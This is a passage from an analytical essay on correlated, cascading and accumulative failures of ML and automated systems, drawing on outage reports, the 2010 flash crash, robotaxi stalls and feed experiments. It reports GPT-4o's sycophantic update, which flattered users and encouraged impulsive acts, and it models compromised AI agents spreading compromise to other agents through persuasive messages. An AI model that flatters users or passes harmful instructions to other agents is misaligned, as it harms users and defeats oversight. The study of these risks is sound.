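Buying from several suppliers helps against monoculture only if their models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues also compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different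 companies.

Newer measurements mostly show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Chen gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small count, but the low end of Chen's 95 percent interval is 3.0 percent, still above the prediction.

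*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a standard test that all 37 of its models got wrong. In some cases, the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed.

Results for particular pairs of models can look contradictory. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The forecasting correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome, so even forecasters with nothing in common will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

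The effect of accuracy also seems to vary with the task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. However, stronger models failed in more distinct ways, which is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

A buyer can reduce the risk of models failing together by choosing suppliers whose models are less alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much two models have in common from how well a compression program could shrink their answers when it processed them together. They adjusted for the mix of characters in the answers, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers was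 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is about half as much but still above chance.

These figures measure how much protection a second supplier adds. None of them can serve as r in the formula, because they describe different models answering the same question, while r describes two uses of one product, usually with different inputs.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

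Cloudflare carries and screens traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score each request for signs that it came from a bot. A file lists the traits, called features, that the model considers. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot makers change tactics quickly. Cloudflare (2025) explains in detail how the file brought the network down.

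1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file began to return duplicate entries.
2. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates took the file past 200, and the software crashed.
3. From about 11:20, visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The engineers were updating the database in stages, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led the company to suspect an attack.
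4. At 14:24 engineers stopped the automatic files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old one. Most traffic recovered, and everything was working by 17:06.

CyberInsider reported that the outage affected thousands of websites and services, including X. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019. Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have blocked people as well.

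The limit of 200 was the kind of safeguard that the bounded-failure view relies on. It capped memory use as intended, but the software wasn't designed to keep using the previous file when a new one exceeded the limit.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As the blackout continued, the cars sent requests faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

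Waymo data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city, so this is probably a count of stoppages too. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of crews at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

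Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, the day after the blackout began, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A self-driving car that stops when in doubt holds up a few drivers, but hundreds stopping at once can block a city's emergency routes. A fallback that is safe for one car may therefore not be safe for the fleet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, the state a car should reach when it can't continue, should be stricter and should exclude waiting in a traffic lane.

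A similar stoppage in China had a cause inside the system. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's robotaxis began stopping in Wuhan, where the company had over 1,000, according to Caixin Global (2026). Police said a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 of them, AP reported. Some passengers were stranded in fast traffic, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

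Waymo's later record is mixed. On 4 July 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). When heavy rain flooded streets in November 2026, the company reduced its fleet and then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists only two disabled or obstructing cars.

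### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI regularly retrains the models in ChatGPT with reinforcement learning. Its 2025 report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that an April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

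Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release, which began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them will have used the updated model in those few days.

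### Learned errors and delivery errors

GPT-4o's flattery was a learned error, because training had put it into the weights and OpenAI delivered them as intended. Cloudflare's failure was a delivery error. Its bot model had learned nothing wrong and failed only because the software around it received a bad file. In San Francisco, the main problem was how the company ran its fleet. Fortune reports that Philip Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety, called the stoppage an operational management failure and did not blame a software fault in the cars.

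Delivery errors are older than machine learning, and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 didn't involve machine learning. CrowdStrike makes security software for business computers. On 19 July it sent out a file of rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as separate from the product's AI models. The rules were written for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st input, so the program never had to read it and testing missed the mismatch. The new rules required a particular value for that input, so the program tried to read it, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

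The faulty file was live for 78 minutes and affected 8.5 million computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. That was under 1 percent of Windows devices, but enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes. About 99 percent of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

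The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages happened in almost the same way. In each, a frequently updated file broke an assumption in the program that read it, and the program had no safe way to respond. Programmers know how to prevent this by checking incoming files and falling back to the last good one. An error that a machine learning model has learned is harder to catch because the product keeps running, and each faulty answer may look normal on its own.

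### Staged release, rollback and mixed suppliers

Defenders of the bounded-failure view reply that companies already have ways to limit mass failures. They can release an update to a few customers first, restore the old version if something goes wrong, and avoid depending on a single supplier. These measures have a mixed record in the four cases.

| Event | Releasing in stages | Restoring the old version | Using more than one supplier |
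|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Not done for this file, and would probably have caught the fault | Stopped new crashes, but did not revive crashed computers | Linux and macOS machines kept working |
| Cloudflare | The file reached the whole network at once | Worked, once engineers had found the cause | Useful to websites that could switch |
| GPT-4o | A small trial missed the fault | Worked, but left earlier conversations as they were | Little help if rival models learn the same habit |
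| San Francisco | No new release caused the stoppage | Nothing to restore | Useful if rival fleets do not need the same remote help |

Staged release works well for faults that show up quickly and obviously. If a company sends an update to 1 percent of its customers and waits a day, a fault that crashes computers within minutes can reach only that 1 percent. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for such files after the outage. Cloudflare has more reason to hurry, since a slow update gives new bots time to work, but even a short trial on a few machines would probably have revealed a crash.

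The GPT-4o trial failed because it measured whether users liked the new version, and training on users' approval had helped to cause the flattery. The update would probably have passed a larger trial with the same measure too. A small trial can also miss faults that appear only at scale. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. A trial with ten cars would not have overwhelmed the remote staff.

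Restoring an old version shortens a failure but doesn't prevent the harm it does in the meantime. Cloudflare took about three hours to get most traffic moving, and OpenAI took about five days from starting its release to finishing the withdrawal. These delays were tolerable because a web page that fails to load or a flattering answer usually does limited harm. An agent that made irreversible payments from a million accounts could do most of its damage within the 78 minutes that CrowdStrike's file was live.

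Fixes can also create new ways for many copies to fail at once. Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional blackout, so cars don't need to request help at each dark traffic signal. This relieves the bottleneck that stopped them in December, but one wrong instruction could now reach every car.

Variety among security suppliers limited the CrowdStrike outage worldwide, and more than 99 percent of Windows devices escaped it. That variety gave less protection to a hospital whose computers all ran the same product. Using different suppliers protects even less against errors that models learn, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

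All four failures ended within days, and none came near a catastrophe. This is evidence for the bounded-failure view, but not for its premise that errors seldom coincide, since hundreds or millions of errors coincided in these cases. The harm stayed limited because most individual failures did little damage and people could still step in.

Shared causes can also weaken those two protections. The San Francisco blackout stopped the cars when fire crews most needed clear roads. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that an earthquake would have been a problem. He and another researcher, Missy Cummings, want companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

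Multiplying the average number of failures by their average cost would miss this danger. Suppose that on a normal day one car stalls, costing $100, and that on one day in 1,000 an earthquake stalls 1,000 cars, costing $100,000 each (again, the figures are invented). About two cars stall per day on average, and the cost per stall, averaged over days, is about $200. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about $400 a day. The true average is about $100,000 a day, because each stall does the most harm on the days when the most cars stall.

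## When automated systems react to each other

A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's output changes another system's input. It can therefore pass through products from different makers with different models, even if each product is working as designed. In a common-cause failure, by contrast, the copies don't need to influence each other. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed a computer that never exchanged data with any other customer's. The San Francisco blackout had elements of both. The dark traffic signals were a common cause, but each car that asked for remote help also lengthened the queue for the others.

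### How a reaction grows

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by $1, and programs that sell when prices fall push it down by another 50 cents. That fall sets off more selling, which takes off 25 cents, and so on. If each round of reaction passes on a fraction g of the round before, then

total = shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the total fall is twice the original shock, or $2. If g is 0.9, it is ten times the shock. If g is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink and their sum has no limit, so the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as buyers who think the share is cheap or an exchange that halts trading.

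When g is close to 1, a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the estimated total. If g is 0.9, give or take 0.05, the total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the shock. If the margin of error is 0.1, the estimate has no upper limit. A measurement of g from a quiet month may also be too low, because programs may react more strongly to a large fall than to a small one.

When g is above 1, the damage depends on how many rounds happen before somebody intervenes. With g at 1.1, ten rounds multiply the shock by about 16, and fifty rounds multiply it by more than 1,100. People have about seven weeks to notice before the fiftieth round if each round takes a day, but only five seconds if each takes a tenth of a second.

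### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

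At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. A previous sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

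The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly. At 2:41 these firms began selling what they had bought, often to one another. Their trading raised the volume, and the sell program responded by selling faster. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders handled more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

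Under the volume rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. In a simplified calculation, if each contract it sold led to five contracts of trading over the next minute, the program would then sell 9 percent of five, or 0.45 of a contract, so g would be 0.45. If each contract sold led to about 11 contracts of trading, g would reach 1. The company had capped the total the program could sell, but not how fast it sold or the price it would accept.

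Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, described a final drop of 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the drop triggered an automatic safeguard designed to detect a chain reaction among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. The safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The sell program kept selling until about 2:51.

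The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved too fast. Each stop protected the firm that made it, but together the stops left some shares with almost no buyers, much as cautious robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent different from those a few minutes earlier, with some shares selling for a cent and others for $100,000.

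The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but CME Group found that orders went instead to other venues, which may not have coordinated with the exchange. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, when the E-mini was already recovering. Exchanges later cancelled trades more than 60 percent off the market price, so sales at half the market price stood. The main indices ended the day about 3 percent down.

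Most of these trading programs did not use machine learning. The sell program followed one fixed rule, and simple rules running at high speed were enough to produce a cascade. Kirilenko and co-authors sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse.

### Accidents that nobody designed

The sell program followed its rule that afternoon, and the firms' automatic stops worked as intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow had developed a theory of such accidents after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and may not see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly spreads to the next.

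*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives examples of how systems differ in complexity and coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody else can take the class if a professor is ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a simple sequence. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called major accidents in such plants "normal accidents", arguing that they are nearly unavoidable if a plant runs for long enough. Minor faults happen all the time, and sooner or later several will combine in a way that gets past the safeguards.

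In January 2023, Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected no fatal risks soon, and their examples of coupling were modest, such as children using a voice assistant to order toys on a parent's credit card. But they thought coupling would tighten as models gained connections to other services, and it has since tightened through agents with access to email, payments and files. To loosen it, they suggested a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation. This would slow a cascade as long as people read the screen before confirming.

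Perrow's theory supports one premise of the cannot-exclude argument, that nobody has listed every route from small errors to very large harm, because the dangerous combinations are likely to be ones nobody thought of. But the theory doesn't predict how large an accident will be or how likely it is, so "long enough" could mean ten years or ten million. Commercial flying also depends on complex, closely linked parts, yet fatal accidents are very rare.

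### Agents that follow one another

A newer paper gives some of these ideas a mathematical form. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a large group of AI agents that act on one another, for example by trading or moving money. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. In their model, the harm that one agent does has three parts:

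harm = common shock + λ × (average harm done by the other agents) + the agent's own error

The common shock hits every agent at once, because they share a model. The number λ, which is at least 0 and below 1, measures how strongly each agent follows the rest. Averaged over the whole group, the harm is

(common shock + average own error) / (1 − λ)

which is the cascade formula again, with λ in place of g.

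In the paper's illustration, agents' own errors cause 0.15 units of harm on average, and a common shock adds 1 unit 3 percent of the time. If the agents ignore each other, the harm averages 0.18 overall and 0.75 in the worst 5 percent of cases. Adding more agents doesn't lower the 0.75, because their own errors average out but the shock hits all of them at once. When the agents do react to each other, with λ at 0.6, the average for those worst cases rises to 1.875. Simulations with up to 2,048 agents matched the formulas to within about 1 percent.

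If λ, which measures how closely agents follow each other, stays constant, following others only magnifies existing shocks. Without a common shock, the group does more harm on average but has no especially bad days. This changes if agents follow each other more closely in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee removed the shared model and let λ rise from 0.1 to 0.6 under stressed conditions, which they again set to occur 3 percent of the time. Harm averaged 0.173 overall and 0.292 across the worst 5 percent of cases. Using different suppliers could not help because the agents already had no model in common. Splitting them into separate groups, each facing its own conditions, helped, but slowly.

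Nobody has tested whether agents follow each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. The evidence they cite on imitation in general is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models an experiment that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. However, models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so a firm's instructions may matter as much as the model it buys.

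The paper also models how a compromise, such as a successful attack, spreads from agent to agent. The outcome depends on the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If that number is below 1, outbreaks stay small. At 1.2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches 31 percent of the agents, and at 2 it reaches about 80 percent.

A compromised agent can compromise others through shared passwords and tools, or by sending a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. Suppose each one compromises an average of 0.8 other agents by the technical route and 0.4 by persuasion. The total is 1.2, and an outbreak can grow when the total is above 1, but a firm that checked only its network would find 0.8 and think itself safe. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded into a harmful act then spreads the compromise by both routes. If it can only pass on the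 persuasive message, these figures would not produce a large outbreak.

### Events that leave no time to react

The paper's main result concerns actions that nobody can undo, such as a completed transfer. Suppose an irreversible event occurs at a constant rate Λ. The chance of at least one such event in a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At an invented rate of one in 10,000 per day, the chance over a year is about 3.6 percent. Monitoring does not appear in the formula, so adding monitors or checking more often cannot lower that figure. A limit set beforehand can lower it by making the action impossible. For example, if a gateway rejects every order above a certain size, no agent can place one, however badly it behaves.

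The result depends on two assumptions and follows almost immediately from them. The first is that the irreversible step takes no time. The second is that its rate depends only on which actions the agent has available, so monitoring and intervention can't change it. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations also show the probability staying the same whatever the monitors do, but this adds little support, because the simulation drew the time of each event without reference to the monitoring.

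Real agents may give some warning. If a monitor shuts an agent down after one strange payment, the agent can't make the next one, and the rate falls after all. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can help if there is a gap between starting an action and its becoming final. They count a compulsory settlement delay as a limit set beforehand, because somebody has to build it into the system. Their result is strongest for fast actions with no warning signs. It can't be used to estimate how likely such events are, because the paper uses illustrative numbers rather than data from a real market.

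### What regulators can see

Central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies coordinate through the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It has warned that AI could make firms' trades more alike and leave many firms dependent on a few suppliers. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. Many relied on general reports of operational incidents, in which AI-specific events are hard to identify.

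The survey findings include no market event that anyone has traced to machine learning. This is weak reassurance, because few authorities collect the data that would reveal one. Nagaraj and Lee add that market totals alone can't show whether agents are imitating each other or responding to the same hidden cause. A crash in which learned models all sold together might look like any other crash.

The record may also be clean because firms have kept AI away from their most important work. In the same 2025 report, the FSB found that firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, told a seminar that November that adoption was "not yet transformational", though it could amplify existing weaknesses.

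By June 2026 the FSB was paying more attention to agents, which firms were already using for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for firms that use AI. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, including against risks from agents. The FSB describes its practices as a menu and has no power to impose them.

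### Products without a trading halt

Defenders of the bounded-failure view can answer that markets already have safeguards, and that these have worked. A five-second pause ended the fall in the E-mini in 2010 while the program that had helped to start it was still selling. When US share futures dropped sharply at the start of an overnight session in December 2018, CME imposed several ten-second pauses. It said these had prevented even harder falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). That is the exchange's judgment of its own safeguard, and it can't be checked against what would have happened without the pauses.

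Current rules combine pauses with hard limits. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, S&P 500 futures can't move more than 7 percent overnight from a reference price set that afternoon, and a move of more than 3.5 percent within an hour triggers a two-minute pause. Unlike the pause, which depends on detecting trouble in time, the 7 percent limit holds even if nobody understands what is happening.

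An exchange can do this because every order for its futures passes through one place, it can detect a problem from a single price, and it can stop everyone from trading. Accenture's shares traded in several places, so slowing trading in one of them was not enough.

Few everyday products have an equivalent. A robotaxi company can halt its own fleet, but San Francisco's dispatchers could only phone Waymo and wait. If two companies' cars blocked each other, neither company could move both fleets.

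Prices in online shops can spiral upward when sellers' pricing programs react to each other. Suppose one seller's program sets the price of a book 25 percent above a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 1 percent below the first seller's. Each round raises both prices by about 24 percent, and a $40 book costs more than $1 million after fifty rounds. This does little harm, because nobody has to buy the book. The same loop would do more harm if it set the price of medicine that people needed that day, unless the marketplace had capped the price.

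Agents from different companies that email one another have the least protection. No single operator handles all their messages, there is no price to show that something is wrong, and nobody can pause every agent at once. Banks can delay or refuse payments that agents make, but an agent can delete a file or send another agent a harmful instruction without making a payment. An email provider can cap how many messages each account sends per hour. If each harmful message still leads to more than one other, the cap slows the spread without stopping it. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the problem and has the authority to stop agents that belong to other companies.

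## Slow harm from feeds and chatbots

Accumulative harm builds from many small effects rather than one large event, so a product could cause it for years while working normally. It gives no signal like the price drop in a market crash, which appears within seconds and lets an exchange halt trading.

If a product with 2 billion users raised each user's chance of dying in a given year by one in 100,000, perhaps by reducing their sleep (the figures are invented), it would cause 20,000 deaths a year. A city with a million users would have 10 extra deaths on top of roughly 8,000, a total that varies by about 90 from year to year by chance alone, so no coroner or newspaper there would notice the increase. An alarm triggered when a single incident kills more than 50 people would never go off, and laws that measure harm per incident would not cover these deaths either.

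In the loss product, the loss per action is minute and the number of copies is huge. The number of actions before someone stops the feed or chatbot has no natural limit, because nobody sees a reason to stop it.

Small harms can add up to a large total without becoming a catastrophe. If a billion people each waste a minute, they lose about 1,900 years in total, but nobody dies and no society breaks down. Small harms become a catastrophe only if they cause many deaths or weaken something society depends on until it fails.

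### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden catastrophe from gradual weakening in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under the decisive hypothesis, AI would cause human extinction or permanent collapse through a large, abrupt event, usually caused by a system far more capable than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a long series of less severe disruptions wears down society's ability to recover, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

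The two hypotheses also differ in how the damage spreads. In the decisive case, one system reaches every important part of the economy and keeps pushing it towards the system's own goal. In the accumulative case, many systems each affect part of society, and the changes reinforce one another. For example, fake videos might reduce trust in the news, which would make it harder for a government to warn people about a cyberattack.

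Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fakes manipulate voters, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automated trading makes markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

That ending limits what the scenario can show about everyday products. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, and the scenario also includes pathogens engineered with AI's help. Feeds and chatbots might make a collapse more likely or more severe, but something much more violent triggers it. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies and what early warning signs would precede it. Without knowing either, nobody can tell how close a society is to the threshold.

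Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI can act as an existential risk factor by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, and by affecting the security of information. An existential risk factor may not threaten humanity's future by itself, but it makes another catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. A race between states to lead in AI could also increase risk by discouraging both safety precautions and cooperation on other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, and they don't try to work out the net effect.

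Even a small risk factor could matter a lot. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a war that would kill 100 million people, and that feeds, by making the public angrier, raise it to 1.1 percent. The expected toll rises by 100,000 deaths a year, but this amounts to only about one extra war in a thousand years, so nobody could confirm or exclude the effect from the historical record. To rule out a catastrophe in this wider sense, a company would have to put an upper limit on how much its product increases other dangers, as well as on the damage its outputs do directly.

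### The case against feed rankers

The argument that feeds were already an urgent problem predates ChatGPT. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon wrote that the Facebook feed, YouTube's homepage and similar systems maximised clicks and time spent, which are only weakly related to what users care about. They wanted systems to recommend what people would choose if they had more information and more time to think.

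They also estimated the harm. People spent at least 2.4 billion hours a day on these services, or 100 million years of human life each year. If better recommendations would improve that time by 1 percent, then 1 million quality-adjusted life years were being lost annually to poor ones. (A quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equivalent.) They said the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. Their main argument didn't depend on it, because they mostly valued the work as practice for controlling much more capable AI.

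By 2020 others had extended the argument to public health. Measles killed about 140,000 people in 2018, although a vaccine exists. If better recommendations could have prevented a tenth of those deaths by countering false claims about vaccines, they would have saved 14,000 lives. The tenth is an assumption, as is the 1 percent in the earlier estimate. Neither figure comes from an experiment that changed what people saw and then measured their health or happiness.

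Commenters on Vendrov and Nixon's essay focused on this gap. One of them, Rohin, checked the sources for the claim that feeds were harming people and found little to support it. One source was about how phones affect people's ability to think, and Rohin asked why recommendations should be blamed when email could as easily be the cause. Rohin was unsure whether feeds were a major problem. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative".

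Rohin also objected that people who change a feed without a specific fault to fix could easily make it worse. If users could tell a feed in plain language what to show them, many might ask for examples of how terrible their political opponents are, and polarisation would rise.

A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommendations didn't know how anyone would measure whether a feed was aligned with its users. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it has a reason to offer what people will keep paying for. But people may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a documentary-heavy service made them cancel, it would be hard to say which choice showed what they wanted. Another user replied that YouTube's recommendations kept them watching longer than they wanted, and proposed asking, as a minimum test, whether people are better off because the recommendations exist.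 The subscription argument is weaker for free services, which earn more from ads when people stay longer.

### Myanmar

The mass killing most often blamed on a feed took place in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and found that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters earlier that year that social media played a "determining role". In November 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

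The claim that Facebook's ranking caused deaths depends on several steps, some much better supported than others. Hateful posts about the Rohingya were certainly widespread, and in 2018 Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military that had millions of followers. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that algorithms designed to increase engagement had actively promoted such posts. That is plausible, since angry posts attract comments and shares, but nobody outside the company could test how far the posts would have spread under a different ranking.

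The hardest question is how many people would have died without Facebook. Serious violence against the Rohingya had also broken out in 2012, when few people in Myanmar had internet access, and an organised army did most of the killing in 2017. The fact-finding mission called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to violence. If the feed was responsible for even 1 percent of 10,000 deaths, that would be 100 deaths. This is far below a global catastrophe, but more harm than nearly any other everyday ML product has plausibly done.

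### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In an experiment, researchers can assign feeds at random, so the groups differ only by chance and by what they see. In an early experiment in 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock hid some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 Facebook users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, by about a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers argued that even this small effect mattered because, at Facebook's scale, it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

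Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run much longer trials. Guess and colleagues reported two of them in *Science* in 2023, one with more than 20,000 Facebook users and one of similar size on Instagram. Some participants saw posts in chronological order, while the others kept their ranked feeds. Over three months, the chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation, so the ranked feed in the trial may have carried less of it than usual.

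Two later experiments on X did find effects. In one, which Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, about 1,250 volunteers used a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. The extension identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. According to the researchers, feelings towards the other party in the United States change by about 2 points in three years. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last, or whether it would grow if the feed stayed that way.

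In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week trial of X's feed ranking with nearly 5,000 users, which they published in *Nature* in 2026. People who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way did not move back by a comparable amount, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. The trial found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility to the other side.

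This asymmetry makes the 2020 trials less reassuring. Nearly everyone in them had used ranked feeds for years. If a ranked feed changes people mainly when they start using it, and the change persists, turning it off for three months will have almost no effect. The trials are still good evidence that removing the ranking wouldn't quickly calm American politics.

### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

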